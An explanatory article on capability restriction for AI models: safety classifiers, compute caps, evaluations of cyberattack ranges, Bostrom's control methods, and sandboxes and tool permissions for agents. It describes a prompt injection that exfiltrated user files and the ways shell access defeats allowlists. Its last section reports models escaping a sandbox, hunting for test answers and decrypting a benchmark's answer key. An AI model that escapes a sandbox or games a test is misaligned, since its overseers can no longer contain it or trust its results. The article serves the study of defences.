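# Restricting what AI systems can do, with and without a view of their internals

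## What counts as restricting a capability, and what are black-box and white-box conditions?

A capability restriction is a measure that stops an AI system from doing something it could otherwise do or have learned to do. Developers use such restrictions when a system is useful enough to sell but some of its abilities could cause harm if misused. Most current discussion concerns large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software or work as agents that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Some restrictions act on the computing power, tools, users and text that surround the model, while others read or alter the numbers inside it.

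In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model that could find flaws in software and exploit them, which means turning them into working ways to break in. This skill is dual-use, meaning it can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. A bank's security team and a thief might ask the model the same question. Anthropic released the model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, again describes one underlying model under two names, and organisations can now apply for the less restricted one through verification programs. The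 skill has also grown. In Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), an unreleased research model found critical flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. Some of these flaws would let an attacker run programs on another person's machine with little or no action by its owner.

The developer of such a model could limit it at many points. It could leave text about attacks on software out of the training data. It could train the finished model to refuse, or try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge. Once the model is in use, the developer can cap how much work it does. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists five levels of reasoning effort for the two models and the ability to run several subagents in parallel. The developer could cap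 the effort level or the number of subagents. It could also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can reach, to keep it from trying a flaw it has found on a live system.

Restrictions can also vary by user. Trusted access gives vetted users a less restricted version of a model, as with Mythos 5, and can come with conditions. When Anthropic opened vulnerability scanning with Mythos 5 to enterprise security teams in August, it required human review of the work, according to *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026).

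For everybody else, Anthropic put safety classifiers around the model, which are separate automated systems that label a request or an answer as allowed or blocked. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers. When a request set off a classifier, the system fell back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing, and informed the user. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic with models of this class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. After the launch, it suspended all access to both models and later restored it.

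A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Tuning a classifier to block more requests usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and Anthropic said it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers on the cautious side. The company reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but those sessions include attempted break-ins as well as harmless requests, such as help with biology homework. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless requests that the classifiers block, which nobody can calculate from the 5% figure.

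### Capability and behaviour

A capability is something a system can do when someone makes a skilled effort to get it to. Its behaviour is what it usually does, and the two can differ greatly. A model may refuse every request for an attack program during a month of ordinary use and still write one for someone who words the request cleverly. Elicitation is a deliberate effort to get a model's best performance on a task, through careful prompting, better tools, repeated attempts or extra training. A jailbreak is elicitation aimed at getting past the model's safeguards.

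In one test, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of cyberattack tasks with classifiers blocking requests outright, and the model made no progress on any of them. The test involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, so it is good evidence of what happens when users accept a refusal, but it doesn't show what a determined user could get.

The capabilities of a model can also differ from those of the whole system built around it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so their capabilities as models are identical, but they differ as systems. A capability restriction reduces what a system can be made to do, in some domain or in general, and it need not change the model. It can also worsen answers instead of blocking them. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 gave deliberately poorer answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

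Restrictions divide further into suppression, which leaves the capability in the model but blocks or hides it, and removal, after which the model would have to learn the capability again. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the common methods this way. Measures around the model, such as filters, and interventions on its internal activity while it runs can only suppress a capability. Training a model to refuse also mostly suppresses. Leaving data out and unlearning may achieve removal, although several studies that the paper cites found traces of unlearned knowledge that could later re-emerge. Developers do not always make clear which of the two they have attempted. ITPro quoted Anthropic as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, which could describe either. Testing may not distinguish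 them either, since a model can fail to show a capability that it still has.

### Weights, activations and tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A token budget is the number of tokens that a model may process and produce on one task. Fable 5 could take in up to 1 million tokens and produce up to 128,000, so a developer or customer could set a budget far below those limits.

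The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model computes. They stay the same for every user and every request until somebody trains the model again. The activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a given text, and they change with the text. In a much simplified layer, call the incoming activations **h** (a list of numbers) and the weights W (a grid of numbers). The layer computes

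**h′** = f(W**h**)

where f is a fixed, simple function, and passes **h′** on to the next layer.

Further training, including unlearning, changes W. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, **h**, instead of its text, and leaves W unchanged. The simplest probe multiplies each entry of **h** by a number learned from examples, adds up the results and raises a flag if the sum passes a threshold. Steering changes **h** while the model runs. To shift the model's output, the developer adds or subtracts a chosen direction **v**, so that **h** becomes **h** + a**v**, where the number a sets the strength.

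### Access is not understanding

Under black-box conditions, whoever imposes a restriction sees and controls only the model's inputs, its outputs and what surrounds it. Under white-box conditions, they can also read or change the model's activations or weights. Someone with full access to a large model has billions of numbers and, at first, no idea what any of them represents. Understanding them is a separate achievement, usually called transparency. The name "white-box" is a little unfortunate because it suggests that access includes this understanding.

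Restrictions differ in how much the developer must understand about the model's internals. Refusal training automatically adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more likely, and the developer can run it without knowing what any single weight does. To build a probe, the developer needs labelled examples and a pattern in the activations that correlates with the label. To find and edit the weights behind a particular piece of knowledge, researchers need a causal account of how the model produces it. Siddiqui and colleagues note that even then, such edits are local and often fail to generalise.

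Training on filtered data fits neither the black-box nor the white-box condition well. The developer removes the unwanted texts from the collection and then trains the model by a standard recipe. This requires control over training, which no customer has, but it doesn't require a view of the model's internals at any stage. The developer does have to understand the data, especially which texts give rise to the capability.

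The table gives the usual position of five parties. An open-weight model (last row) is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

| Party | What they can see | What they can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own requests and the answers | Wording, and whatever settings the product offers | Black-box |
| Business customer building on the model | All text passing through its own product, and the agent's actions there | Standing instructions, tools, sandbox, token budget, extra filters, choice of users | Black-box |
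| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to show, from answers alone to the internals | Test requests; the model itself only by agreement | Black-box, unless the developer grants more |
| Developer | Training data, weights, activations, and such traffic as it retains | All of these, and everything around the model | White-box, with control of training |
| Anyone who downloads open weights | Weights and activations, but often not the training data | The downloaded copy and everything around it | White-box, without control of the original training |

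The auditor's position varies most. In a brief initial window, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards, meaning one technique that would work across many requests. An outsider can thus learn a good deal about whether a safeguard fails, but it is much harder to judge from the model's text alone whether a capability has been removed from the model.

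The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies, whereas Anthropic could suspend Fable 5. People who download the weights can also discard every filter around the model and wear away its refusals with further training. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore regard controlling the training data as the most robust defence for open-weight models, and they cite recent work that used it to make models robust even under white-box access.

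### Bostrom's four methods

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard catalogue of restrictions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before today's language models existed. He was writing about machines far more intelligent than people. He started from what economists call the principal-agent problem. For example, someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot easily check how hard the agent looked, and the agent will not be living there. Bostrom used the term "control problem" for the case where engineers are the principal and an AI is the agent, and he thought any solution had to be in place before the AI became superintelligent. He divided solutions into capability control and motivation selection. EA Forum's *Capability control method* defines capability control as restricting what the AI can do. Motivation selection tries to restrict what the AI wants to do.

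John Danaher, discussing the chapter in 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes four methods of capability control. One of these, boxing, limits the AI's contact with the world. Physical boxing puts the AI in a container without robotic arms or other ways to act, perhaps inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, since a machine could generate these with its own circuits. Informational boxing restricts what passes in and out, in the extreme case allowing only typed questions and "yes" or "no" answers. Today's sandbox recognisably derives from boxing, though Bostrom doubted that a box would hold a very capable AI that could manipulate the people at the other end.

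Stunting limits the AI itself, by giving it slow hardware, less memory or data from only one narrow field, such as peptide chemistry. Limiting compute and filtering training data are similar methods. The difficulty is deciding how much to stunt a system, because it may overcome light restrictions but is of little use under heavy ones.

Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it does better by cooperating. In the most detailed version, the AI's final goal is to receive tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that its principals prepare in advance and destroy if it tries to seize them. The first token yields 99% of all the satisfaction the AI can ever get, the second yields 99% of what then remains, and so on. Suppose the AI has 100 points of satisfaction still to gain, 99 of them from the next token, and believes its risk of losing that token is at least 2% if it defects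 and less than 1% if it cooperates. Defecting then lowers the satisfaction it can expect from that token by more than 0.99 points. All the later tokens together are worth one point, most of which the AI could expect to collect by cooperating, so it has no reason to pursue long-term plots. Bostrom still had doubts, because the AI might come to distrust the people who hand out the tokens and take precautions against them, and those people might be unable to tell whether its work really benefited them.

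Tripwires are tests that shut the project down if the AI crosses a set limit. A behavioural tripwire detects attempts to get out of the box. An ability tripwire responds when regular testing finds a new skill or suspiciously fast improvement. Both work under black-box conditions. A content tripwire monitors the AI's internal processing, for instance for changes in how it represents its final values. This requires access to the internals and a good deal of transparency, because engineers have to know what a represented value looks like before they can set an alarm for it. Bostrom also expected that developers might grow impatient with alarms that kept interrupting their work.

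EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four ways to shape an AI's motives instead of controlling its capabilities. They are direct specification (writing down the goals or rules), domesticity (giving the AI only modest ambitions), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out the right values) and augmentation (starting from a system with decent motives and making it more intelligent). Danaher reasonably found it confusing that incentives count as capability control when they overlap so much with these methods. An AI that behaves well to earn reward tokens could still do the harmful thing, so the reward scheme alone does not restrict its capabilities under the definition given earlier.

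### Controls on data, learning and system

Siddiqui and colleagues group methods by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. They use the term "capability control", as Bostrom did, but apply it to existing models and leave out incentives, which he included. To control what a model learns from, a developer can filter a large collection of text, assemble a small one to teach chosen abilities, or generate artificial text. All three depend on finding almost every text that contributes to the unwanted capability.

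Controls on learning change the model during or after training. The developer can show it examples of refusal, reward answers that human raters prefer, attempt unlearning, or train it against a simulated attacker. The paper also puts steering in this group because the developer needs data and computation beforehand to find the right direction, even though steering is applied while the model runs.

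Controls on the system around the deployed model include standing instructions placed before the user's text, filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Information-flow control also belongs in this group. It labels each piece of incoming information by how trustworthy or confidential it is and carries the labels through to the output. A rule can then, for example, deny access to a bank account whenever untrusted text has influenced the request. If the labels are correct, such a rule can give a guarantee, whereas a classifier gives only a probability.

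This division into three layers does not match the one between black-box and white-box conditions. The paper describes system controls as operating independently of weights and internal representations, but a probe on a deployed model does the job of a filter while reading the internals, so it doesn't fit the scheme well. The three layers are convenient for deciding who in a company has to act, and when, but less helpful for working out what a view of the internals adds.

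### Would a well-aligned model need restricting?

Alignment is the effort to make a model follow human intent and values. Developers commonly train for alignment and capability control together, but Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat them as separate goals. Their main reason is that alignment depends on context. An explanation that is proper in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control, as they define it, sets hard limits that hold in every context. They add that a developer who treats capability control as a by-product of alignment will tend to focus on training and neglect measures available after deployment.

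Alignment training is known to make models somewhat worse at other tasks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. The paper also conjectures that most of this loss comes from capability control, and cites as support that models often refuse harmless requests. This support is weak because, as the paper itself says, the two kinds of training are too entangled for anyone to isolate the source easily, and because whether an unnecessary refusal counts as "control" or "clumsy alignment" is largely a matter of labelling.

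One objection is that separate restrictions are redundant because a fully aligned model would keep its own dangerous abilities in check. Siddiqui and colleagues call this view "Alignment Sufficiency". They reply that attackers manipulate a model's context-sensitive judgement, so security needs a strict restriction that still holds when alignment fails. This reply is persuasive for existing models but less so against the objection as stated, because a fully aligned model would by assumption recognise the manipulation.

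A stronger reply is that a model that receives only text cannot always distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones, however good its values are. A question about a flaw in a company's software may come from the company's security staff or from an attacker. Somebody has to check who is asking, and trusted access does this outside the model. Alignment also comes from training, so whoever holds the weights can train it away.

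The same reply is a problem for limits meant to hold in every context, since Anthropic created Mythos 5 because it wanted to lift a limit for some users. The paper's example of an absolute prohibition is detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. A ban without exceptions is easy to defend in that case but not for software flaws, and Siddiqui and colleagues concede that dual-use knowledge makes absolute limits difficult to draw.

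## How far does limiting compute limit a model?

A limit on compute, the amount of calculation a computer carries out, applies to everything a model does, so it does not require defining the boundaries of a dangerous subject. Developers use compute at two stages. Training compute is used to set the weights, once for each version of a model. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is used to run the finished model, and every request uses some. Limiting training compute generally reduces what a model learns, but limiting inference compute only suppresses a capability, because the model has learned just as much and can simply do less calculation when it responds.

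Developers can limit inference compute in several ways besides setting a token budget. A reasoning-effort setting controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. A cap on turns limits how many times an agent can take an action and read the result, and a cap on parallel copies limits how many agents can work on a job at once. A rate limit restricts how many requests an account can send in an hour or a day, which delays a long job but does not prevent it. All of these work without a view of the model's internals. Most of the evidence on their effects comes from evaluators, who cap their own tests to keep them affordable and comparable.

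Agents use far more tokens than the 128,000 that Fable 5 can produce at a time, because an agent calls the model again at every turn and the model rereads the record of its earlier work. Budgets for one task therefore run to millions of tokens, and the total depends on how tokens are counted. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, gives each run ten hours, one graphics processor and 5 million tokens. A new input token counts as one token, an output token as two, and an input token stored from an earlier call as one-tenth. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new ones and rereads 20 million stored ones therefore handles 20.5 million tokens but uses 2.7 million of its budget.

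### What a tenfold cut removes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of budgets most closely, mainly on cyberattack tasks. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran part of their private test collections with unusually large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They compared models from before November 2025 with models released that month. The earlier models tended to lose track of long tasks or fail to recover from mistakes, so bigger budgets raised costs but did little to improve results. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

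AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate. As a formula, with B for the budget and S(B) for the success rate:

**S(B) = S(B₀) + b × log₂(B / B₀)**

Here B₀ is any budget with a measured success rate, and b is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the budget adds. A tenfold cut undoes about 3.3 doublings, since log₂(10) ≈ 3.3, so it lowers the success rate by about 3.3 × b percentage points.

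AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so b is roughly 5.4 points per doubling. Cutting the budget by 90%, from 50 million to 5 million tokens, then removes about 18 points and leaves a success rate of about 12%, two-fifths of what it was. A second tenfold cut would give a negative success rate, so the relation can only hold in a middle range, between budgets too small for any success and budgets large enough for everything the model can do.

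About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A cap of 10 million would have prevented those solutions without affecting the other tasks that could be solved. AISI warns that its samples are large enough to establish the trend but too small to determine exact success rates.

A cap on compute rules out long tasks first. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI took 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, and looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each. The number of tokens needed rose roughly as T to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, where T is the time a skilled person would take. With a power of 1, halving the token limit halves the length of the longest task that fits within it. AISI also estimated a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds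 80% of the time. On the trend it fitted to leading models, this horizon was about 14 hours with 50 million tokens and 2 hours with 2.5 million, so a twentyfold cut in tokens shortened it about sevenfold.

### The simulated networks

Most of the tasks in those studies test one skill at a time. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI used two cyber ranges, or simulated networks for practising attacks. They represent a company's network, which takes 32 steps to overrun, and an industrial control system, which takes seven. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and progress again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model.

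The 59% is a relative gain. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the company range with 10 million tokens. With 100 million it averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That is a gain of about six steps, or 19% of the whole attack. The table compares these results with those of two later models. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from the technology news site The Decoder.

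| Model | Release | Tokens per run | Average steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100 million | about 22 |

With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, eighteen months of model development increased the number of steps completed almost sixfold, while a tenfold larger budget increased it by a factor of 1.6. Cutting Opus 4.6's budget from 100 million tokens to 10 million would therefore reduce the steps it completes from 16 to about 10, which is still about eight more than GPT-4o completed on the same budget.

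A cap works better against the complete attack. AISI estimates that the company range would take a human expert about 20 hours, and as of July 2026 no model had finished it with less than 30 million tokens. A cap below that level would have prevented every full takeover in those tests, but it would not have prevented the earlier steps, and a real intruder can do damage well before the last one. On the industrial range, the most recent of the seven models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, so a cap could have reduced its progress only slightly. A later version of Mythos Preview completed that range in three of ten attempts.

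AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also compares models at a fixed budget, this time on the narrow tasks and with only 2.5 million tokens. With that cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Seven months later, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the collection, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had timed human experts on only some of its collection. Still, the cap that limited Sonnet 4.5 to tasks of about 16 minutes did not stop Mythos Preview from finishing a full day's work, so a developer would have to reset any such cap with each release.

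The newest results come from AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than the company range and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Even with some allowance for the error, a spending cap that stopped that run would also prevent customers from spending $50 on one job.

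### Where extra compute did not help

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested large budgets outside cybersecurity. It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with ten runs per task. In half of the runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the level evaluators typically use, pooled over both kinds of run. The last column divides that gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

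| Benchmark | Subject | Budget, in tokens | Gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
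| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The two software benchmarks have similar figures in the fourth column but different ones in the last. TerminalBench gained little because its usual budget was already close to the maximum tested, and all six models were still improving there. Performance on SWE-Bench Pro had nearly levelled off. AISI's summary of the work reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%, so neither result means that these tasks need little compute. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because it is based on twelve tasks and varied widely between models.

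HealthBench is the exception. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times larger added almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the questions may depend on what a model knows, that the automated grader may have missed further improvement, or that the set-up may have been a poor fit for the task. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and little where feedback is weak or absent. The feedback runs support this for Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it was not.

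This affects which restriction to choose. Breaking into a network is a long task that gives the model feedback as it works, because an exploit either works or fails. A request for a dangerous fact, such as how a toxin acts, is probably more like a HealthBench question. None of these studies tested such requests, but if the two are similar, a token budget small enough to block the answer would also stop the model from answering much else.

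More compute also does not help a model that lacks the necessary ability. On the company range, Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the tested budgets, apparently because it could not complete certain steps. A compute cap does not meaningfully restrict a model in that position.

### Useful work and harmful work

A token cap limits how much text a task can use, whatever the task's purpose. The bank's security team and the thief need about the same number of tokens to search a program for flaws, so a cap stops both or neither. It also stops long tasks that nobody considers dangerous. AISI mentions MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. That is ten times the largest budget in the 32-step attack.

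There is some evidence that a moderate cap on compute would hurt attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of attack exercises, with BOTS v1, which tests the defensive work done in a company's security operations centre. It takes finished runs and works out what each would have achieved on a lower budget. Success on Cybench rose with spending. On BOTS v1 extra spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score at a lower cost than some of its rivals. It would be rash to generalise from two benchmarks, because much defensive work consists of finding flaws before an attacker does, as in the security audits for which Anthropic opened Mythos 5, and that work should respond to budgets much as attacks do.

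Price is not much of a barrier either. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run on the narrow tasks cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is very high at small budgets, where almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A cap below the budget where this cost is lowest therefore makes each success more expensive, even for an attacker who can afford many short attempts, but it does not rule out the attack.

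### Several accounts and downloaded copies

A budget applies to whatever unit the developer can count, usually a task or an account, so someone with ten accounts has ten budgets. How much the extra budgets help depends on whether ten short attempts can replace one long one. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed total budget among one, two, five or ten independent runs and counting a success if any run succeeded. At the largest total budgets, ten short runs beat one long run on average on all five benchmarks. The success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, but by only about 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

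Two of their findings favour the developer. Splitting helped only when each short run still had enough tokens to make progress, roughly half a million to 3 million on the software and mathematics benchmarks. A cap well below that level would be hard to overcome by adding more runs. The newer models also gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath, apparently because they made better use of a single long run. The researchers did not include the cyber tasks in this analysis. An attacker who needs a single run of 30 million tokens to take over a network may get little from ten separate attempts at 3 million each, but one who is looking for any flaw in any of a hundred programs can easily divide the job. To enforce a cap against the second attacker, the developer has to know which accounts belong to the same person, which it cannot learn from metering alone.

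Developers can't cap the compute used by a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, because it doesn't run on their servers. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it, copies can run "on private systems beyond monitoring". The only remaining limit is how much compute the user can pay for. At developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively.

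The cheapest of these models was also the weakest, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on the company range as Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. That comparison dates from July, however. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, matches Mythos 5 on three newer ranges with stronger defences, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are open, nobody can ration its use the way Anthropic can still ration what each customer gets from Mythos 5.

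### Human-level hardware

Bostrom's "stunting" included slow hardware and small memory. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, tried to quantify such limits for artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They proposed keeping its speed, working memory and storage at or below human levels. They estimated from the number of connections in the brain that it can store at most 10¹⁵ bits, and they cited Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second. For safety, they wanted the system to have far less storage than the brain. They argued that with more than about 10 gigabytes, it could keep an offline copy of Wikipedia and so have permanent access to a large part of human knowledge.

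They acknowledged the main weakness, which is that the brain may not use its operations efficiently, because evolution shaped it for particular tasks. A machine limited to the same number of operations could therefore still think better than a person. A machine might also buy computing power online, so they added software restrictions, including a ban on rewriting its own code and a set of built-in human biases. They conceded that general intelligence might be impossible under such tight constraints, and that the design could not be extended to a safe superintelligence. The proposal also assumed an AI modelled closely on the human brain. Language models have not developed that way, so figures for the brain are a poor guide to how much compute to allow them.

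### Limits on training compute

Limits on training compute act before the model has acquired the capability. Most such proposals address governments and cover AI in general, since a ceiling on training cannot block cyberattack skills without also limiting the rest of software engineering. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines what such limits would require. One plan it reviews, *A Narrow Path*, would require developers to obtain licences above set amounts of compute, as part of an effort to prevent superintelligence for two decades. Another, *Keep the Future Human*, would enforce ceilings through the chips themselves. Barnett and colleagues add their own plan to stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. Its attraction is that rival states could easily check compliance, because advanced chips come from a few dozen large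 and fragile factories.

Barnett and colleagues judged that writing down a compute threshold and imposing controls at the level of a data centre face no technological hurdle. They judged that hardware that can run models but can't train them efficiently would take significant effort. They gave their lowest rating, reserved for measures without a working prototype, to chips that enforce rules on their own use and to controls on consumer computers.

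Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed ceiling permits more capable models each year. Several of the plans therefore restrict research into such methods, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. A training limit also doesn't affect models that already exist. Barnett and colleagues point out that once dangerous systems have been trained, governments would have to control how people run them. Governments would need the same control over models trained below the ceiling, because a model can become more capable without further training, as Opus 4.6 did when it went from 9.8 steps to 16.

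## What do limits on tools and permissions guarantee?

Limits on tools and permissions determine what an agent's work can affect, unlike a cap on compute, which limits how much work it can do. A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer connects it to tools, which are functions such as "read emails", "send message" or "run this command". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The application around the model sends it the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model returns either an answer or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If it returns a request, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer.

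A model can only request an action. Ordinary software decides whether to run each tool call, and it can apply a fixed rule that no wording in the conversation will change. Limits on tools apply in that software, or further out in the operating system and the network, so they work without a view of the model's internals.

Much of the research on limiting tools and permissions concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same conversation and may follow either one. The user means no harm, unlike a thief who asks a model to find flaws in a bank's software.

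### Allowlists and the command line

The simplest restriction is an allowlist, a list of the tools an agent may call. Security engineers write such lists on the principle of least privilege, granting only the permissions the task requires. An assistant that reports on sales needs to read the sales database but not change it, so its access can be read-only. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes finer settings in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. Users can let the agent read a folder, read and write in it, or read and write without deleting. Passwords and access keys can stay outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can't leak them.

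Permissions that look harmless separately may be harmful together. An agent with read-only access to a private file cannot damage the file, but if it can also send email, it can disclose the contents. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, similarly point out that isolating a program from the rest of a computer does not prevent misuse of the functions the program is allowed to use.

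A single general-purpose tool can make a list of restrictions ineffective. Suppose a developer allows an agent to read one folder and run Python programs, but forbids it to delete files or connect to the internet. A Python program can do both, so the agent can still do everything the list forbids. The rule that allows Python matches only the program's name and doesn't limit what the program does. A command line, or shell, is even more general because it can start any program on the machine.

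Such permissions are common. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's computer and originally asked for approval before most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without asking. The company found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, such as the program that runs Python code, which it considers essentially equivalent. A developer can restore the limit by enforcing it in the operating system, beneath the command line, where it applies to any program the agent runs.

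### Sandboxes and their gaps

Anthropic added a boundary of this kind, a sandbox, to Claude Code in October 2025. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox stops commands from modifying files outside the current working folder and lets them reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each address against a list. The operating system enforces these limits on every script and program that a command starts. Each limit depends on the other. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private files, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

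According to Anthropic's documentation, this sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools and its connectors to outside services still run directly on the user's machine. A user can restrict those too by running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, however, calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. The virtual machine around Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

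Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software has been dependable and that the weak points were components it had built itself. Outsiders found three flaws that let a downloaded project run code on a user's machine before the user agreed to trust the project. Cowork's list of permitted internet addresses has to include Anthropic's own service, and an outside report showed that hidden instructions could make the agent send a user's files to an attacker's account there. The sandbox enforced its rule correctly, but permission to reach an address included permission to use every function there. Anthropic then restricted this traffic to the user's own session, and it now regards each entry on such a list as a grant of capabilities.

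### Agents that exceed their task

AI models sometimes breach restrictions without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic says its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It says one model also identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The company expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

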